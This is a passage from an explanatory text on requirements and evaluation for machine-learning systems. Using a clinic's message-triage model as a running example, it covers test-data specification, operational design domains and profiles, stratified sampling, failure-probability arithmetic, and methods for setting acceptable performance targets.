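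Jin and colleagues' finding that models explore new topics far more than they clarify old ones is less secure than the overall scores. GPT-5.2 averaged almost 20 turns over 101 interviews, which implies about 2,000 questions, but the paper's breakdown of GPT-5.2's questions by type adds up to only 437. Jin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

In the third study, people conducted the interviews and a model read the transcripts afterwards. For *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (June 2026), Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues worked with the security company eSentire. Their system, LENS, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to process twelve interviews of about an hour each, in which staff described how they worked. It first extracted the requirements that staff had stated, then used a description of the company's software to infer others that nobody had stated.

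The best run found all the stated requirements, and 73% of what it extracted was correct. The researchers tried four settings for the randomness of the model's output and chose the best one on the same twelve interviews, so new interviews would probably give a somewhat lower figure. The sample was also small. The run extracted 22 requirements from twelve hours of conversation, and about 16 of them were correct.

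Two thirds of LENS's false entries arose when somebody mentioned doing a task by hand and LENS recorded a wish to automate it. People complain about parts of their job for many reasons, and some would be sorry to lose the tasks they complain about.

In the second step, LENS was designed to make that kind of leap, and it produced 104 unstated requirements. Two of the company's experts, neither an author of the paper, judged whether each would save time. On average, they said yes to 75%. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54), and both found many of the ideas new. In almost half of their comments, they complained that the proposals lacked technical detail, and in about a sixth they said that the company's tools could not do what LENS proposed.

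An idea needs to do more than save time to count as a requirement. In an interview about assessing security analysts' performance, someone mentioned that listening to recorded calls took hours. LENS generated a proposal to transcribe and analyse the calls automatically, which could well save the team leader time. But the analysts whose calls the system would examine might object, and the experts' ratings did not measure that. Sivakumar and colleagues present the proposals as starting points for discussion, and say that a stricter definition should include whether a proposal is lawful, ethical and acceptable to the people it affects.

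In the January and June studies, people approved many suggestions they had not made themselves. Neither study measured how many they would have approved regardless of what the model proposed, and the simulated client in the February study could not accept new ideas at all. A nurse who has never thought about babies with fevers should accept a suggestion to consider them. But people may also accept suggestions because they sound professional, and the team may then build and test them as if somebody needed them.

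A team could use decoys to measure how readily people approve suggested requirements. Suppose the clinic's programmers show the nurses 20 suggestions, including five plausible ones taken from a different kind of business, such as a hotel's booking desk. If the nurses approve four of those five, their approval of the other 15 is weak evidence that they need them. The programmers can also ask the nurses, for each suggestion they accept, to name a patient from the past month for whom it would have made a difference. A nurse who already needed the requirement can usually name one, and that case can become the first test.

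## How requirements decide which inputs count as in-distribution

A list of cases to test does not specify how many of each kind to include. The clinic's team may know that it has to test typed messages, Spanish messages and messages from relatives, but the same model can score well or badly depending on how many of each the test contains.

Teams usually take those proportions from whatever data they happen to have. They set aside a random fifth of the examples, for example, as the test set and train on the rest. Because the split is random, both parts contain the same kinds of input in roughly the same proportions. Researchers call this an in-distribution test, which means that the test inputs match the kinds and proportions of input in some reference population. Here that population is the dataset itself, so the test can't show whether the dataset resembles the messages the clinic will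 receive next year.

If a dataset has a flaw, the training and test sets split from it will both have it. Giunchiglia and colleagues recount that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers compared scans of infected patients with a common set of chest scans that all came from children. The resulting models distinguished adults from children instead of detecting Covid-19. A test set from the same data would contain the same children, so such a model would do very well on it. A developer who had first written down the requirement "detects Covid-19 in adults" would have had a reason to reject the comparison scans before training began.

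*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports a less obvious case in a public collection of children's chest X-rays used to train and test pneumonia detectors. Within the training images, properties of the image files alone were nearly enough to predict the diagnosis, but predicting from them failed on the collection's official test set. A team that tested on a random split of the training images could have rated a model highly even if it had learned nothing about lungs.

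Random splitting can also put near copies on both sides of the split. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Pictures of the same runway look so alike that the researchers kept them together, in either training or validation. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audits a public archive of test data, in which one dataset measures recognition within a single home. But the dataset's natural use is load monitoring (working out which appliances are running), which needs a model that works in other homes.

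The clinic has the same problem with patients who write often. If a patient's message from Monday is in the training data and the follow-up from Tuesday is in the test set, the model has already seen part of the conversation. For scanned financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends holding out later time periods and whole institutions, and reporting results on familiar and unfamiliar layouts separately. The clinic could similarly test on its most recent months and on patients absent from the training data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation, which has to come from the requirements.

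### Test data as a requirement

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, drew a practical conclusion from this. Kuwajima and colleagues, who work for the car parts maker Denso, observed that developers either do not know how their test data relate to the data the system will meet in operation, or simply assume that the two are similar. They proposed that the customer and the developers agree on a specification of the test data at the start of the project, and treat it as the main part of the model's requirements. It would list the conditions the model will meet, the share of each, and the performance required in each. Their invented example concerns a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles:

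| Conditions | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The target for pedestrians is higher by day because more of them are about.

Under this proposal, choosing the training data becomes part of the design. Berry counted the training data as part of the specification, which would mean that adding 5,000 examples changes what the customer has agreed to. If the test data are part of the specification instead, the developers can collect, discard and invent training examples as they like, and the customer can still hold them to a fixed standard. The customer can also read the table above without knowing anything about machine learning.

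Kuwajima and colleagues did not try the proposal on a project, and they admitted that nobody had an organised method for describing the environment in which a model will work. Two older ideas can help with that description: one from the car industry for specifying which inputs a system should handle, and one from software reliability research for specifying how often each input occurs.

### Which inputs, and how often

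An operational design domain is a written description of the conditions and inputs for which a system should work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a domain by listing parameters, each one's range of values and, where relevant, how often the values occur. In the paper's example, a model assists with take-off, and the domain for the component that contains it covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

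Writing the limits down exposes two problems. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the design is not for cargo aircraft or somebody has missed a requirement. There are also too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train on, so the developers restrict the model to airports at sea level or higher, and something else has to handle lower airports. The customer can see and dispute both restrictions. If they existed only as gaps in a dataset, people might not notice them until the model was already in use, for example during a cargo aircraft's take-off.

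A domain can also be too wide. The original domain for a dataset of runway images allowed camera positions that no landing aircraft would take, so *LARD 2.0* (2026) narrows the permitted approach path.

A missing parameter is harder to notice than a wrong limit. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fit every listed parameter but would fall outside the domain if its description included one more. Suppose the clinic describes its domain by language, length and channel, but not age. A message about a baby with a fever then fits the description, even if the team collected all its data before the clinic took on children.

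An operational profile states how often each kind of input occurs in use. The clinic's domain might include messages in Spanish, and its profile would add that they make up one message in 50. One message is enough to check against the domain, but checking against the profile takes a set of messages. A test set of 500 messages, all inside the domain, would still violate the profile if half of them were in Spanish.

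Pai (2025), who works on safety requirements for learned aircraft components at NASA's Ames Research Center, makes a related distinction in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. An input is in-domain if it is consistent with the defined input space, and in-distribution if it is consistent with the function that the designers intended. At the clinic, an insurance company might use the patient website to ask for someone's records. Its message is typed, in English and of ordinary length, so it is in-domain. It is still out-of-distribution, because the designers didn't build the model to judge how urgent an insurer's request is. Pai wants the surrounding system to keep both out-of-domain and out-of-distribution inputs away from the model.

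### Failure probability depends on both

With a profile in hand, a team can define how often a model fails. Pai uses this formula:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. The term 1(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is the probability that the next input is x. The sum is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong. Someone has to decide which outputs count as wrong and which use of the model Pr(x) describes. Both decisions are requirements, and the model has no failure probability until someone makes them.

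Nobody can list every possible message, so in practice a team groups inputs into kinds. If a share w of the inputs is of one kind, and the model gets a fraction e of that kind wrong, the kind contributes w · e to the total:

Pr(failure) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, estimated reliability in this way by dividing the input space into small cells. They noted that developers usually collect similar amounts of training data from every category because the model should do well on all of them. That is often sensible for training, but a team may then learn nothing from the dataset's proportions about the proportions in use.

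The same arithmetic works for recall. Suppose the clinic starts to send transcripts from its answering machine through the model as well. On urgent messages that patients typed, the model's recall is 95%. On urgent phone transcripts, which contain misheard words and half-finished sentences, it is 70%. If 90% of urgent messages are typed, overall recall is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

If half of them are typed, it is

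0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

With 40 urgent messages a day, the same model misses three a day in the first case and seven in the second. Even in the first case, phone transcripts make up only a tenth of the urgent messages but account for 1.2 of the three missed.

The shares in this calculation are shares of the urgent messages, because recall is measured only on those. They can differ from the shares of total traffic, since people who feel very ill may prefer to phone. If 360 of 400 daily messages are typed and 40 are phoned in, and each group includes 20 urgent messages, the total traffic mix is 90/10 but the mix that matters for recall is 50/50. A team that used the total traffic mix would expect three missed urgent messages a day and get seven.

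### The same model for different users

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (November 2026), Zhao, who was also first author of the 2021 study, applies this reasoning to products that answer many kinds of request. Zhao argues that a language model has no single reliability. Two people can see the same model fail at different rates because they ask for different things, and they may also disagree about what counts as a failure.

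Zhao's main numerical example comes from an experiment by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on a reading test with yes-or-no questions and 55.2% on a second test, with multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The researchers then varied the share of multiple-choice questions that a user was supposed to ask. They calculated whole ranges of plausible values for each mix, but plain weighted averages of the scores show the same pattern:

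| Share of multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The two models are nearly equal for a user who asks mostly yes-or-no questions, but about 26 points apart for one who asks mostly multiple-choice questions. The middle row weights the two tests by size. Anyone who pools the answers from both tests into one score uses the same weighting, perhaps without realising it, and that weighting depends only on how many questions each test's makers happened to write.

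None of the three mixes represents real users, as Zhao acknowledges. The 55.2% may also be wrong. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, scored 82% on the same test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that GPT-4o did better on that test than both GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, but their table puts it far below both. Either the text or the table must be wrong. The arithmetic holds either way, but the example may exaggerate how uneven GPT-4o's performance was.

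The mix does not always matter this much. If a model performs equally well on every kind of input, every mix gives the same result. Claude's two test scores were close, so its figures in the table change little from one mix to another. In a simulation with known failure rates, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that using a wrong mix shifted their estimate by less than one percentage point. A team can therefore measure performance on each kind of input first, and put effort into estimating the mix only if the results differ.

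Zhao also separates two purposes of testing that teams often confuse. One is to find faults to fix, for which strange and difficult inputs are most useful. The other is to estimate how often the product will fail in use, which requires inputs in realistic proportions.

E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products shows why the number of faults is a poor guide to the second question. About a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The methods in the previous section, from Weaver to error analysis, mostly find faults. A clinic that has used them to fix 30 kinds of failure has probably improved its model, but it still doesn't know how many urgent messages the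 model will miss next month.

### From a written scope to a sampling plan

To find that out, the team has to turn its description of the intended use into instructions for choosing test inputs. Aviation offers a worked model, because its safety authorities ask for the data to match a written domain. (One of the teams that Nahar and Lewis studied never learned which inputs its model was meant for, and could not have begun.)

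Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, describe a camera system that detects drones near sensitive sites. Experts in the field first described situations in which the system would have to work, such as a small drone approaching a built-up area at two o'clock on a clear winter afternoon. From these the team derived a list of conditions:

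- the drone has two or four rotors and measures between 0.5 and 1 metre;
- the area is urban, suburban or countryside;
- the time is between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.;
- the light ranges from sunny to slightly cloudy.

Experts should also state how often each condition realistically occurs. Some unusual cases are rare but belong in the domain, such as a drone painted green to blend in with grass, so the team has to include them in the test on purpose. The team left out others, such as distant aeroplanes that look like drones. Leaving them out is justified only if they really are rare, and the team noted that customers could ensure this by not installing the system near airports, which made the exclusion a condition on how people may use the product.

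The domain description required drones to appear evenly across the picture, but in 70% of cases in the data they were in a narrow area at the centre. A model trained on those pictures might learn to detect drones only there and miss one entering from the side. The team cropped and combined the old pictures to make new ones in which the drones were spread evenly. It split the data into training and test sets only afterwards, so nearly identical pictures could end up in both unless it kept all the crops of one picture together.

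Belcaid and colleagues chose the even spread rather than measuring it. The system's radar normally points the camera at the approaching object, which would put most drones near the centre, but they decided not to rely on the radar. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means their test measures performance under a demanding assumption, which may differ from performance in normal use. A plan should record whether its proportions reflect such an assumption or normal use.

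The clinic can follow the same steps. Its staff list the conditions that might affect the model, such as the channel, the language and who is writing. They estimate how often each occurs among urgent messages, perhaps from a two-week tally. Then they decide how many messages to test from each group, or stratum.

A purely proportional sample would serve the small groups badly. If the clinic tests 400 urgent messages in a 90/10 mix, only 40 of them are phone transcripts, and a recall of 70% measured on 40 messages has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. It is better to test 200 of each:

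| | Typed | Phone transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of urgent messages | 90% | 10% |
| Urgent messages in the test | 200 | 200 |
| Messages the model flagged | 190 | 140 |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| Margin of error | ±3 points | ±6 points |

Simply pooling these results would understate the clinic's overall recall. The model flagged 330 of the 400 messages, or 82.5%, but the 50/50 mix exists only in the test. Weighting each group's recall by its expected share gives 92.5% again. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the same advice: a team may deliberately oversample rare, critical cases, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection and corrects for it when estimating overall performance. Here, oversampling widens the margin of error for the clinic's overall recall only slightly, from about 2.5 points to 2.8, and cuts the margin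 for phone transcripts by more than half.

Finding the urgent messages takes the most work. If one message in ten is urgent, doctors have to read about 2,000 typed messages to find 200. They can't pick them only from the messages the model flagged, because that would leave out every urgent message it missed, and measured recall would be 100%. If only four urgent phone messages arrive each day, collecting 200 takes 50 days.

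The written result should give the recall for each group as well as the overall figure, so that a clinic with more callers can work out its own overall recall. It should also list what the team left out and why. Leaving out messages in Polish because the product does not support Polish is a limit of scope, and somebody has to decide what the software does when one arrives. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) adds a requirement that the estimator mark its output as invalid whenever the inputs lie outside the domain. The clinic's software could pass messages in Polish straight to a nurse. Leaving out messages because two doctors disagreed about them is different, because patients will go on sending such messages and the test score will be too high without them.

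How finely to divide the inputs is a matter of judgment. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) compares data with the prescribed distribution one parameter at a time, in line with European aviation guidance. This is manageable but can miss combinations. A test set could contain the right share of Spanish messages and the right share of messages from relatives, but no Spanish messages from relatives. Testing every combination soon requires more messages than the clinic will ever receive. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests merging categories where a rough comparison is enough, such as treating dogs and cats as "animals". The clinic could merge all languages other than English and keep apart only the groups it has reason to think the model treats differently.

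### When the mix is unknown or changes

A team with a new product has no record of how people use it, and even an established team may not be allowed to read what its customers write, as at Microsoft. User feedback is not an adequate substitute, because the few users who send it may not be representative. When nobody can defend a precise profile, Zhao recommends working with a range of plausible ones.

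This is easy for the clinic. If p is the share of urgent messages that arrive by phone, overall recall is 0.95 − 0.25p. If the staff can say only that p is between 5% and 30%, recall is between 87.5% and about 94%. If the clinic requires at least 90%, it needs to know only whether p exceeds 20%, and a rough tally may be enough to tell.

Use also changes over time. Pai points out that a failure probability holds only while the input distribution stays stable, so a requirement should state the period it covers. Kuwajima and colleagues want teams to keep comparing operational data with the test data, and at least to detect when the two have diverged. If more patients start to phone the clinic, the team can put the new share into the formula and recalculate without labelling any messages. But if the clinic buys different transcription software, the 70% itself is out of date, and doctors have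 to label new transcripts.

Zhao proposes a written record of the users, the product version, the definition of a failure, the profile and the scoring method. It also includes a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier review. In Zhao's invented example, the owners of a service that answers customers' questions about bills will accept it only if they can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. The test gives an estimate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so they do not accept the service. Zhao notes that this does not prove the service fails too often. The owners need more evidence, a better service, or both. Zhao presents all of this as a research agenda and has not tested it as a whole.

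A profile can also be too coarse. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of an older open model, LLaMA-2-13B, by as much as 76 percentage points. If the profile has one entry for "questions about a bill", the team still has to test the different ways customers phrase and lay out such a question, or its estimate may hold only for the wording it chose.

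### What a representative test leaves out

Even a perfect sample of the intended use says little about rare and serious cases. If one urgent message in 2,000 concerns a baby with a fever and the model misses every one, overall recall falls by 0.05 percentage points. No reader of the overall figure would notice, even if the sample happened to include such a case. Kuwajima and colleagues remark that for systems that can kill people, the worst case matters more than the average. Cases like this need a test of their own, with enough examples to give a clear answer and a separate line in the report, so that good results on common messages cannot make up for failures on them. (Deliberate attacks need separate treatment too, because an attacker picks whichever input works and follows no profile.)

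Two models with the same score on held-out data can still behave differently on other kinds of input. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test pictures, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

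Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. Their results were close on pictures from the camera types in the training data, but differed more on pictures from a new type. In a model for skin conditions, some of the variation between skin types was small enough to be due to chance, though for one type it looked systematic.

D'Amour and colleagues explain that the training data do not contain enough information to choose between the copies, because many different models fit the data equally well and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They contrast this with cases in which the training data favor the wrong solution, such as a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had made around suspicious lesions. In such a case, one would expect every copy to fail in the same way.

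Their results are strong evidence against trusting a random split, but weaker evidence against the approach in this section. If an eye clinic expects to buy new cameras, those cameras belong in its domain, and a sampling plan that treats them as a separate stratum would reveal which copy of the model handles them badly. But the team can do this only for changes it foresees. For other changes, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check behaviour an ordinary held-out test does not measure. A team can compare results between groups, test on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change single details of an input, as in CheckList's invariance tests.

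The experiment also suggests that a test result may not hold after retraining. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress test result as a fact about one trained model, not about the method that produced it. If the clinic retrains its model next year on the same messages with the same code, the new model may again score 95% on typed messages but well above or below 70% on phone transcripts. The doctors' 400 labelled messages are therefore worth keeping for the retest.

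## How a team can decide what performance is good enough

The clinic can learn from a representative test that its model finds 95% of urgent messages, but not whether 95% is enough. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", but gives no number. It doesn't prescribe a measure either, since "accuracy" here means doing the intended job well. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, expect the technical standards now in preparation to set out procedures but let each provider decide what level of error is acceptable. The provider then has to document which measures it used and why they were appropriate.

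### What the usual measures hide

So far, one in ten of the clinic's messages has been urgent. Suppose the staff narrow the definition to messages that need a clinician within the hour, and 20 messages in 1,000 meet it. The model still has a recall of 95%, and its false alarm rate, the share of other messages it wrongly flags, is 5%. It flags 19 of the 20 urgent messages and 49 of the 980 others. This means 19 of its 68 flags are correct, a precision of 28%.

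Under the old definition, 100 of the 1,000 messages would have been urgent. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the model would have produced 95 hits and 45 false alarms, a precision of 68%. A data scientist interviewed by Vogelsang and Borg complained that most people don't understand that precision depends on how common the target is. If a contract specifies only 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the nurses can't tell how often a flag will be right.

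A single score leaves out even more information. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.43. A second model that misses 11 of the 20 urgent messages instead of one, and raises 13 false alarms, also has an F1 of 0.43. The first model's F1 is 0.97 if the team calculates it for the non-urgent messages.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues judged 32 performance measures by two standards. The first is that a model that gives the correct probabilities should get the best expected score. The second is that a measure should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither.

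One example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a group of 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. When researchers corrected the probabilities, accuracy and F1 got worse. The corrected model classed more women as high risk, which caught more cancers but also produced more false alarms, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

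A minimum recall is not much better as a pass mark, because a model can meet it by flagging everything. Berry (2021) calls recall and precision vague measures because even when people agree that one value is good and another is bad, they can't say where the boundary between them lies. The transcripts of the clinic's phone messages also lack a clear boundary. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026), a study of speech recognition, reports no evidence of a universal threshold at which people find a transcript acceptable, since what is acceptable can vary with the reader and the context.

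A team therefore has to base its performance target on something outside the model. It can start from how much harm people will tolerate, how well people do the same task, or how the consequences of errors compare with those of the current way of working.

### Working down from tolerable harm

Aviation regulators classify failures by the severity of their effects and set a maximum probability for each class. Pai shows how to derive a requirement for a neural network from such a limit. The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft, but Pai analyses only the part that warns the crew when the aircraft taxis towards a restricted area. The network detects "No Entry" signs in footage from a camera that films the ground ahead.

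Pilots also watch for the signs themselves, so the loss of a warning counts as a minor failure, for which the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment, which Pai adapts, divided the risk among the system's parts and allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the learned component misses. It then halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000, assuming that an aircraft meets two such signs on an average four-hour flight. (The halved figure is in effect an allowance per sign, although Pai states it per flight.)

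The network can miss the sign in some images. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the system must detect the sign within 85 metres. Subtracting the distance covered during reaction and braking leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection. The network processes 12 images in that time, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them.

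If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign follows the binomial formula:

Pr(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses. At p = 0.124, the sum equals the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000. On these assumptions, even a network that fails on one image in ten would miss signs at only a quarter of the permitted rate.

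The weak point is the assumption that the images fail independently. The 12 images come from one approach to one sign, so fog or a low sun will affect most of them. If all 12 succeeded or failed together, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. A weaker correlation can also put the system over the limit. Suppose the view is poor in 1% of approaches, and the network misses 60% of images in those approaches and 9.5% in the rest. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the system now misses about one sign in 150, or 33 times the limit.

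Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but uses the assumption only to set the requirements, which the team must then verify on real, correlated images. Pai also argues that a network that meets the requirements will meet the safety objective by construction, but the foggy approaches show that a miss rate of 10% per image does not guarantee this. The requirement that matters is the one for the whole sign, which Pai's list also includes. To show directly with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, a team needs about 15,000 separate approaches without a single miss. Pai's cautious estimate for testing the rate per image is 26,393 independent images, and 12 images of the same sign do not count as 12 independent images.

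The derivation also leaves out false alarms, as Pai acknowledges. If false alarms didn't matter, the system could confirm a sign after a single detection, and a network that missed 49% of the images would then meet the objective. The rule of six in 12 makes sense only if false alarms matter, so they need a limit too.

The clinic can reason in the same way, though no regulator will supply its first number. At 400 messages a day, of which 2% are urgent, it receives 2,920 urgent messages a year, and a model with 95% recall would miss 146 of them. Suppose the nurses reach most of these patients in time, but one missed message in 50 leads to serious harm, or about three patients a year. If the doctors will accept at most one, the model can miss no more than 50 urgent messages a year, which requires a recall of 98.3%. The team can check the "one in 50" against the clinic's records, but somebody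 has to take responsibility for setting the limit of one patient a year.

### People as the reference

When nobody can agree on a tolerable level of harm, a team can ask how well people do the task. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases requirements for image recognition on human performance. Its principle is that if a change to a picture does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's.

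To find out which changes people tolerate, they showed pictures to about 2,000 participants for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. They altered the pictures in eight ways, changing the contrast, brightness or focus, shifting the colours in two different ways, or adding frost, noise or the flaws that file compression causes. A score from 0 to 1 expressed how much each alteration degraded the picture. For each type of change, the researchers then looked for the score at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. This gave two kinds of requirement:

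- **Correctness-preservation:** as long as people's accuracy holds up, the model must be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. Checking this requires the right answers.
- **Prediction-preservation:** as long as people stick to their answers, the model must keep its own answers as consistently as it does when the change is barely visible. Nobody has to label the test pictures.

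For frost, people's accuracy held up to a score of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. The two limits can be much further apart. For changes in contrast, accuracy held up to 0.77, but people began to change their answers at 0.28.

None of 13 image models met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the shortfalls ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to about ten points. One common model lost 0.45 points of accuracy when the researchers added noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so the test could not show whether the model had got worse. The rule also requires 95% confidence that performance has not fallen at all, which is so strict that a model whose performance stayed the same would usually fail. A team that copies the method should state how large a drop it will accept.

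In another respect the requirements are lenient, because they compare a model's performance only with its own performance before the change. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model that is right about one picture in three both before and after the change satisfies correctness-preservation, so a team also needs to set a minimum accuracy for ordinary pictures. The human limits may not apply to a different collection of pictures either. They stayed stable across different subsets of the same collection, but the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for a second collection with blurrier pictures. And because each limit is defined by a significant drop in human performance, researchers with fewer participants would tend to detect the drop later and overestimate people's tolerance.

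Berry's *Time line of Validation of an AI, A, for task, T* bases the pass mark on human performance. Experts perform the task on a representative set of inputs before anyone builds the model, and the model passes if it does better than they did on the same set. Berry (2021) treats the average recall and precision of the people who prepared the reference answers as the humanly achievable level. At the clinic, three doctors could each mark which of 500 messages are urgent, settle their disagreements, and compare their original marks with the agreed ones. If they had found 92% of the urgent messages on average, the model would have to find more than 92%.

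Comparing the model with doctors guards against demanding the impossible, but the doctors helped write the answers they are scored against, which inflates their scores. The standard also depends on whom the clinic chooses for the comparison. Three doctors with a quiet afternoon will do better than a nurse on a busy Monday, but the model will change the nurse's work. Matching human performance also doesn't guarantee an acceptable result, since the chest pain message went unread until the afternoon under an entirely human process.

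### Comparing errors with what they cost

The remaining approach asks whether people make better decisions with the model than without it. Many models produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which people act. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this choice should follow from the consequences of each error. A cut-off of 10% means that people will accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. The value of using the model is then its net benefit:

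Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n · t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of real cases that the model flags, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of people, and t the cut-off. At t = 0.1, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a real case. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero, so the model is worth using only if its net benefit is above zero and higher than that of treating everyone.

In the ovarian study, the decision was whether a woman needed advanced or conservative surgery. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX correctly identified 414 of them and raised 164 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have scored 0.43. Using the model would spare 296 women an unnecessary operation but miss 20 cancers. The scores are close because a 10% cut-off counts each missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary operations, so the 20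 misses offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided.

Clinicians from different countries put the sensible cut-off anywhere from 5% to 40%. At 5% they would accept 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, and at 40% they would accept 1.5. ADNEX beat both alternatives over that whole range, so the clinicians could conclude that the model was useful without agreeing on a cut-off. They would have needed to agree if the best option depended on the cut-off they chose within that range.

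The clinic can do the same calculation. Suppose each flag interrupts a nurse, and let w be the number of false alarms the staff would accept to reach one urgent patient sooner. An option's value is then w times the number of urgent messages it flags, minus its number of false alarms. The table also includes a list of danger words, with invented results, because the clinic could use one instead of a model.

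| For 1,000 messages | Urgent flagged | False alarms | Value if w = 2 | Value if w = 3 | Value if w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing, as now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything | 20 | 980 | −940 | −920 | −800 |
| Word list | 14 | 30 | −2 | 12 | 96 |
| Model | 19 | 49 | −11 | 8 | 122 |

If an early catch is worth only two interruptions (w = 2), the clinic should leave things as they are. At three, the word list is the best choice. Above 3.8, the model is best, because it finds five more urgent messages than the list while raising 19 more false alarms. The clinic can also use the table to set a minimum standard for the model. At w = 9 and a recall of 95%, the model would do worse than the word list if it raised more than 75 false alarms per 1,000 messages, and worse than making no change if it raised more than 171. The clinic still has to add the cost of building and running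 the model.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise an objection to all such calculations. Giving errors relative weights assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, and many people reject that assumption. But even if the clinic refuses to name a weight, it accepts some number of false alarms for each urgent message when it sets a cut-off, whether or not anyone has calculated that number.

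Pai's method, which starts from harm, produces a fixed minimum recall. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for one in decision theory, because the right level depends on how common the condition is and how many false alarms come with it. A team can combine the two approaches by treating the limit on harm as a constraint and using costs to choose among the options that satisfy it. At w = 9, the model in the table is the best option on costs, but its recall of 95% is below the 98.3% that followed from the doctors' limit of one harmed patient a year.

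### Qualities without an obvious number

These methods work best on errors that people can count. *Non-functional requirements for machine learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2023) covers other qualities, such as fairness, explainability and security. The researchers interviewed ten practitioners, then ran a survey and analysed up to 30 responses per question. Half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden and nearly half were researchers, so the survey percentages describe a small and particular group.

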